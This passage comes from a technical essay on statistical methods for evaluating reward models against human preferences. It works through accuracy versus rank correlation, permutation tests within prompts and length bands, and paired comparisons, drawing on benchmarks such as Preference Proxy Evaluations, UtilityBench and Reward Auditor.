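| R, P, Q, S, T: p | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Both scores rise when the unresolved pairs are excluded, but the evidence gets stronger only for the first reward model. The second reward model's p-value rises from 0.12 to 0.15 because random rankings also do better on the smaller set of pairs.

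Dropping every pair of models whose confidence intervals overlap is cautious. Two intervals of ±10 points stop overlapping when the ratings are 20 points apart, but if the errors are independent, a direct test of the difference is significant at about 14 points (own calculation). A tester who wants to keep as many pairs as possible can resample the votes many times and keep the pairs whose order hardly ever changes. The choice of pairs should use only the human votes, because dropping pairs after seeing which ones the reward model got wrong would make the test invalid.

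### Training nine language models

A reward model's agreement with a human ranking of models would be more useful if it also predicted how well the reward model works in training. Frick and colleagues tested whether it does, using nine reward models that were popular or had done well on the original RewardBench.

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
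2. Each reward model scored all the responses. Its favourite became the "chosen" response for that prompt, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the "rejected" one.
3. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine resulting datasets with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.
4. The nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models competed on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and received 12,190 votes.

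The model trained with Athene-RM-70B came first among the nine, with a rating of 1216. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama's 1178, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues then checked which of PPE's measures had predicted these ratings. Accuracy predicted them best, while the Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no relationship with them. The researchers suggest that accuracy works better because it evaluates each choice separately, whereas a ranking of models combines thousands of choices into 20 positions.

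Two of the scorers show how much this combining can hide.

| | Accuracy | Kendall tau |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.29 |

The Skywork model makes more mistakes on individual votes than the length baseline, but its mistakes mostly cancel out over the 1,600 votes for each model, while the baseline's consistently favour models that write long responses. Both kinds of error are harmful in training, where the reward model has to choose between responses from one language model. A reward model could rank 20 models well by recognising the style of the strong ones and still choose poorly between responses from one model (own reasoning). The Llama model trained with the Skywork reward model was among the weakest of the nine.

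In a post accompanying *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and the Spearman correlation to choose a judge for ranking language models.

### How much nine results can show

The paper's published scores are enough to recompute the three main correlations. The intervals in this table assume roughly normal data (own calculation).

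| Measure | Correlation with later Arena rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
| Kendall | 0.06 | −0.63 to 0.70 |
| Spearman | −0.05 | −0.69 to 0.64 |

Over nine cases, a correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of 0.35 and must reach 0.58 to pass a one-sided 5% test. Accuracy passes with a correlation of 0.71 (p = 0.017). But Frick and colleagues compared seven measures, and if all seven were useless and independent of each other, the best would reach 0.71 about 11% of the time. They also report a correlation of 0.80 for a version of accuracy that emphasises each reward model's weaker types of prompt. They chose this version after trying many ways of combining the types, so 0.80 probably overstates the true correlation.

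The finding about Kendall is weaker still. A correlation of 0.06 over nine cases is compatible with a true value of 0.6, so the experiment doesn't show that ranking agreement has no predictive value. It also doesn't clearly show that accuracy predicts better than Kendall, since Williams's test, a standard test for the difference between two such correlations, gives a two-sided p of 0.13 (own calculation).

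The result also depends on two reward models from the same developer, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which rank first and second both on accuracy and in the final ratings. Without them, accuracy's correlation with the ratings falls from 0.71 to 0.28. The correlation for Kendall's tau also falls, to −0.52, so accuracy remains the better predictor, but with only seven models left, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero (own calculation). The ratings are also uncertain, since only 19 of the 36 pairs among the nine trained models have confidence intervals that don't overlap.

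The choice of reward models also limits the experiment. All nine were good, with taus between 0.52 and 0.84 on PPE, and differences among good reward models are hard to link to results. Ranking agreement might still help to identify very bad ones. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, for choosing among decent reward models to train a small Llama model with DPO, accuracy on individual votes is probably a better guide than agreement on a ranking of models. Frick and colleagues limit the result to this base model and training method.

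### Ranking responses works better than ranking models

None of this is evidence against using Kendall tau to compare responses to the same prompt. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied that case in a simulation. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data but reversed a different share of the preferences for each one. They then used each model in turn as a stand-in for true human preferences and treated the others as imperfect copies. This let them measure policy regret, the quality lost by optimizing a language model for an imperfect copy instead of the stand-in.

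Reward models with higher accuracy generally led to less regret. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method common in RLHF. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different results. In one case, the copies all had an accuracy of roughly 70–80%, and optimizing for almost any of them eventually made the responses worse by the stand-in's scores. In another case with similar accuracies, this hardly happened.

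Wen and colleagues also tested whether more responses per prompt give a better prediction. The figures are Spearman correlations with policy regret.

| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall tau, five responses per prompt | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |

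Five responses gave slightly higher correlations, and the results varied much less. Tau did about as well as accuracy, as expected without ties. When the total number of responses was fixed, using more responses per prompt was generally better than using more prompts. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N sampling, but the results for PPO were mixed.

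The choice of responses may matter more than their number. Accuracy on RewardBench's original pairs correlated at 0.75 with regret under best-of-N sampling, higher than any measure achieved with five newly sampled responses. The study's main weakness is that its "human preferences" came from a reward model with the same architecture as the models it tested, so the errors in the study may be simpler than those of real reward models.

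Later work gives more reasons not to rely on a single agreement score. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can score highly on RewardBench 2 and still give poor RLHF results if it comes from a different model family than the language model it trains. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their accuracy predicted RLHF results only weakly, while a score that also took their reasons into account correlated with those results at 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks. A reward model that picks the right response for a bad reason may fail on new responses where that reason favors the worse response.

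*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) evaluates reward models on individual users' preferences and compares the resulting ranking with how the models rank when used for best-of-N sampling and PPO. The Spearman correlations are 0.26 and 0.37, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. These values are all possible with six reward models, but several would be impossible with five. With six, a random ranking reaches 0.37 about a quarter of the time, and only a correlation of 0.83 or more would pass a one-sided 5% test (own calculation). The new benchmark may well be the better predictor, but six reward models are too few to show it.

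## Scores pooled over many prompts: UtilityBench

Suppose a rater and a reward model each score two responses to each of two prompts.

| Response | Human score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, response C | 8 | 9 |
| Prompt 2, response D | 9 | 8 |

The model prefers the wrong response for both prompts. But when all four responses are pooled in one list, four of the six pairs compare responses to different prompts, and the model orders all four correctly. Only A–B and C–D are inversions, so the pooled tau is (4 − 2)/6 = +0.33. With 50 prompts like these, each with its own range of scores, a model that got every prompt wrong would have a pooled tau of 0.98 (own calculation).

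Shuffling the scores among all the responses doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the difference between the prompts as well as the order within each prompt. It tests whether the model's scores are related to the rater's at all, and they are, because both give higher scores to the responses to prompt 2. Shuffling within each prompt keeps the difference between the prompts. This allows only four assignments here, with pooled taus of 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. The chance level is their mean, 0.67, and the model's tau is the lowest of the four, so p = 1 (own calculation).

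Pooling can also hide real agreement. If the model scored A 8, B 9, C 1 and D 2, it would rank the responses to both prompts correctly but have a pooled tau of −0.33. This is a realistic risk for reward models because Bradley-Terry training uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt, so it does little to set the level of one prompt's scores relative to another's (own reasoning). Yet with four responses to each of 100 prompts, 99% of the pairs in a pooled list compare responses to different prompts.

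Translation researchers have used both approaches. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the WMT contest used a pooled list in 2021 and reported both pooled and grouped correlations in 2022. One handicapped metric that Dilanni and Deutsch describe uses only the source text. It can't rank translations of the same sentence, but in a pooled list its scores can still match raters' judgments of which sentences are hard to translate. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites earlier work with such metrics as evidence that pooled lists may be unfair.

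### Shuffling within 38 groups

Shuffling within prompts is one case of a more general test. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if two quantities are unrelated within each group, the ordinary shuffle is valid there, because each group can be treated as its own small population. The groups can be prompts, sources of data or anything else that might raise both scores.

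Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, applied this test to judgments about questions rather than responses. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions, each with an estimate of how much harm a wrong answer would do. To produce the estimates, language models compared four questions at a time and picked the two where a wrong answer would have the most and least serious consequences for an ordinary adult who relied on it. A Bradley-Terry fit turned these choices into a score for each question.

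Then 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of choice on a sample of 1,500 questions. Half were questions a model should decline to answer, for instance because they lacked necessary information. Three students judged each set of four. The students' ranking of the 1,500 questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the language models' ranking.

A correlation of 0.71 could arise even if people and models agreed only that mistakes on medical exams matter more than mistakes in school mathematics. Lei and colleagues therefore divided the questions into 38 groups, by source dataset and by whether a model should answer them. They shuffled the language models' scores within each group and recomputed the correlation over all 1,500 questions. None of the 9,999 shuffles reached 0.71, so p = 1/10,000 = 0.0001, the smallest value possible with that many shuffles.

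This rules out broad differences between the groups as the whole explanation. It doesn't show how much of the 0.71 those differences explain, because Lei and colleagues don't report the chance level, which is the average correlation across the shuffles. With 1,500 questions, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of at most about 0.03, so a result only 0.1 above their average would usually exceed all 9,999, and the p-value would be the same whether that average was 0.1 or 0.6 (own calculation).

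The groups may also be too broad. SuperGPQA, one of the datasets, covers 285 graduate disciplines. If people and models both rate errors in medicine as worse than errors in history, their ratings will agree within that dataset even if they don't separate serious medical errors from trivial ones. Grouping by discipline would check for this. The test also can't show whether the agreement holds in all 38 groups, since strong agreement in a few large ones could produce the same result.

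### Responses of similar length

Shuffling within prompts controls for differences between prompts, but not for differences between responses to the same prompt, such as length. The length baseline in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* agrees with people more often than chance, so a tester may still want to know whether a reward model agrees with raters for any reason other than length.

The tester can find out by shuffling scores only among responses of similar length. Suppose a prompt has six responses, two of about 100 words, two of about 200 and two of about 400. The rater ranks both 400-word responses first and both 100-word responses last, but prefers the slightly longer response in only one of the three similar-length pairs. A model that scores responses purely by length makes two inversions among all 15 pairs, which gives p = 0.028 if the tester shuffles all six scores. Shuffling only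 within the three length bands leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments. Seven of them have no more than two inversions, so p = 7/8 (own calculation).

The banded shuffle has less power. A model that matched the rater perfectly would get p = 1/720 from the full shuffle but only 1/8 from the banded one. With four responses in two bands, the best possible p-value is 1/4. Evidence from different prompts adds up as before, but each band of two only halves the best possible p-value, so it takes at least five such bands to get below 0.05.

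Some datasets allow hardly any of these comparisons. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, which includes 41 topics with four scientific surveys each. For each topic, people wrote one survey and automatic systems wrote three, with average lengths of about 23,000, 47,000, 42,000 and 2,000 tokens. Only the second and third are similar in length, so length bands would leave one of the six pairs per topic.

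Wider bands allow more shuffles but remove less of the effect of length. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, for items grouped by similar values of any third variable. Their rule gives about 16 bands for 1,000 items. In a later paper with the same main title, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) sort the items by the third variable and pair neighbours. They show that these bands of two need not lose much more power than larger bands when the scores change smoothly with that variable. The tester may use the lengths to choose the bands, but not the scores or ratings.

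No version of this test is exact for a continuous variable. Chen, Hore and Barber cite a proof that a test which controls false positives for every continuous distribution is no better than chance at detecting a real effect. The banded shuffle is approximately valid if length has little effect within each band. To check this, I suggest running the test with length itself in place of the reward model's scores. If length agrees with the human raters better than chance, the bands are too wide.

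With two responses per prompt, the tester can keep more of the data by recording whether the rater and the model each chose the longer response, then shuffling the model's choices among prompts with a similar difference in length. Suppose that in 100 such prompts the rater chose the longer response 70 times and the model chose it 80 times. They would agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% by chance. If they agree on 66 prompts, p = 0.0009 against a coin toss but p = 0.20 in this test (own calculation).

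A good reward model can fail a test like this. Raters may prefer longer responses because they contain more useful information. If so, controlling for length removes some of what the model has correctly learned.

Length is easier to control when collecting the data. The 263 creative-writing pairs in LongJudgeBench have matched lengths, so an ordinary swap within each pair is enough. The standard deviation under chance is up to 3.1 percentage points. In the simplest setting, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, which is consistent with guessing, while Qwen3-32B scored 63.9% with its thinking mode on. The benchmark counts 526 comparisons because each judge saw every pair in both orders, but these come from only 263 independent pairs (own calculation).

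### Weighting the prompts

A tester still has to combine the agreement scores from individual prompts. Chen, Dong and colleagues compute accuracy, Spearman correlation and tau-b for each query and then average them, which gives every query equal weight. The WMT measure that *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) adopts pools the pairs from all sentences, which gives every pair equal weight. The choice can change which of two models scores higher, as in this example (own calculation).

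| | Nine responses, 36 pairs | Four responses, 6 pairs | Share of all pairs right | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27 right | 2 right | 69% | 0.08 |
| Model B | 24 right | 4 right | 67% | 0.33 |

Tau-b is undefined on prompts where the rater ties every response, so those prompts also need a rule. Suppose ten prompts have four responses each. On six of them, neither the rater nor the model has any ties, and the model makes ten inversions in total, for an average tau-b of 0.44. On the other four, the rater ties all the responses. Dropping those four prompts leaves the average at 0.44, while scoring them 0 lowers it to 0.27.

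The p-value is about 0.02 either way, because the same four prompts are undefined in every shuffle. It changes only if the code handles undefined prompts differently in the observed average and the shuffles. If it drops them from the observed average but counts them as 0 in the shuffles, the shuffled averages shrink by 40% and p falls to 0.00003 (own calculation). This mistake is easy to make when one function computes the published score and another runs the test.

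Scoring undefined prompts as 0 biases comparisons between judges. Deutsch and colleagues point out that it penalises a metric for tying all the translations of a sentence, even if the raters tied them too. Dropping undefined prompts instead reopens the loophole that raised Metric-X's average.

Failed judgments also lower the chance level if they count as errors. LongJudgeBench counts a missing verdict as an error. This happens when the documents are too long for the judge or when it refuses to evaluate the content. With no ties, a judge that fails on 10% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest has a chance level of 45%, not 50% (own calculation).

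Averaging within prompts also doesn't make the prompts independent. On the survey topics, GPT-4o-mini had an average tau-b of −0.51 for content when given reference material. That is about six standard deviations below chance if the 41 topics are independent. But the surveys for every topic come from the same four sources, so a judge that consistently underrates one source will repeat the error 41 times. To allow for this, a tester can apply the same random reordering of the four sources to every topic. There are only 24 reorderings, so no result could have a p-value below 1/24 (own calculation).

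Several judges' verdicts on the same prompt aren't independent either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) pools the votes of ten language models on pairs of responses. Treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of resampled sets of 100 pairs, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. The extra results aren't necessarily false positives, because the judges may have real skill, but treating the votes as independent makes the p-values too small. When ten judges score the same responses, a shuffle should move all ten scores for a response together.

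### Is model A better than model B?

Testing each of two models against chance doesn't show which is better. If model A gets p = 0.04 and model B gets p = 0.06, the difference between them may easily be due to chance. Comparing their separate margins of error is also inefficient, because both models are tested on the same prompts. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) notes that two metrics tested on the same samples share most of their chance variation, so an easy set raises both scores.

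A paired permutation test uses this overlap.

1. Compute each model's agreement score on each prompt, for instance the number of concordant pairs minus inversions.
2. Subtract B's score from A's on each prompt and add up the differences.
3. For each prompt, toss a coin and swap the two models' results if it lands heads. This reverses the sign of that prompt's difference.
4. Add up the differences again, repeat many times, and compute p as before.

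The human ratings and the scores within each model stay as they are. Under the null hypothesis, it makes no difference which model's name is on which result.

Suppose reward model A picks the rater's choice on 70 of 100 pairs and reward model B does so on 62. The strength of the evidence that A agrees with raters more often than B depends on how often both models are wrong on the same pairs (own calculation).

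| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 12 | 4 | 26 | 0.04 |
| 45 | 25 | 17 | 13 | 0.14 |

Pairs that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the sum, so only 16 pairs matter in the first row and 42 in the second. The eight-pair lead is stronger evidence of a real difference when the models disagree on fewer pairs.

The swap must match how the data were produced. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) compares translation systems by shuffling their outputs so that each side keeps exactly one translation of every sentence. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) compares metrics by swapping their scores for whole systems, whole documents or single summaries, and each option makes different assumptions about where the variation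 comes from. For reward models, swapping single raw scores would be a mistake. If A's scores run from −2 to 2 and B's from 0 to 100, mixing them gives a ranking that neither model would produce. Swapping complete results for a prompt avoids this (own reasoning).

The paired test in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) assumes that the differences are symmetric around their true mean, because equal averages alone don't justify the coin tosses. This assumption fails if A is slightly better on most prompts and much worse on a few. The p-value can then be inaccurate, especially with few prompts.

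Comparing many models again requires a correction for multiple tests. The captioning audit covers more than thirty metrics, which form several hundred pairs, and applies such a correction before reporting that any two differ. It also trains each learned metric three times, because two training runs of the same metric can differ by more than two different metrics do. A paired test on two trained reward models therefore shows which model is better, but not which training method is better.

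### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses a paired permutation test, but to compare a reward model with itself before and after a change that shouldn't affect which response is better. The ten changes include typing errors in the prompt, longer versions of the responses and translation into another language.

UtilityBench measures the model's confidence in the response that people preferred, which is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the two responses' scores. This invented example has five pairs.

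| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Confidence after | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Fall | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The model's accuracy is 100% both times because its confidence never drops below one half, but its confidence fell on four of the five pairs. The net fall across the five pairs is 0.48. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign, so all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs would be equally likely. Only two reach 0.48, the observed one and the one with all five signs positive, so p = 2/32 = 0.06 (own calculation). Reward Auditor uses a t-statistic instead of the sum, which gives the same p-value because reversing signs doesn't change the size of any difference. With more pairs, it samples the signs at random and adds 1 to both counts,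 as in the shuffle test.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on chat responses. Translating the responses significantly reduced the confidence of 22 models, while lengthening them did so for only four. The test is one-sided, so it can't detect when a model becomes more confident when it shouldn't. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident on longer responses, with an effect size of −0.38, and a fall of the same size would have been highly significant.

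They also checked whether these results predict training outcomes. They picked five reward models with low risk and five with high risk. With each, they trained one Llama model on altered prompts and responses and another on clean ones. The higher the reward model's risk, the less often the Llama model trained on altered data beat the one trained on clean data, with a Spearman correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be among typical ones.

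The test could be adapted to compare two reward models, but the comparison should use agreement scores rather than confidence values. Doubling all of a model's scores raises a confidence of 73% to 88% without changing any rankings. Reward Auditor also doesn't test whether a model agrees with people better than chance. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a confidence of 50% before and after every change, so it would pass the test (own reasoning).
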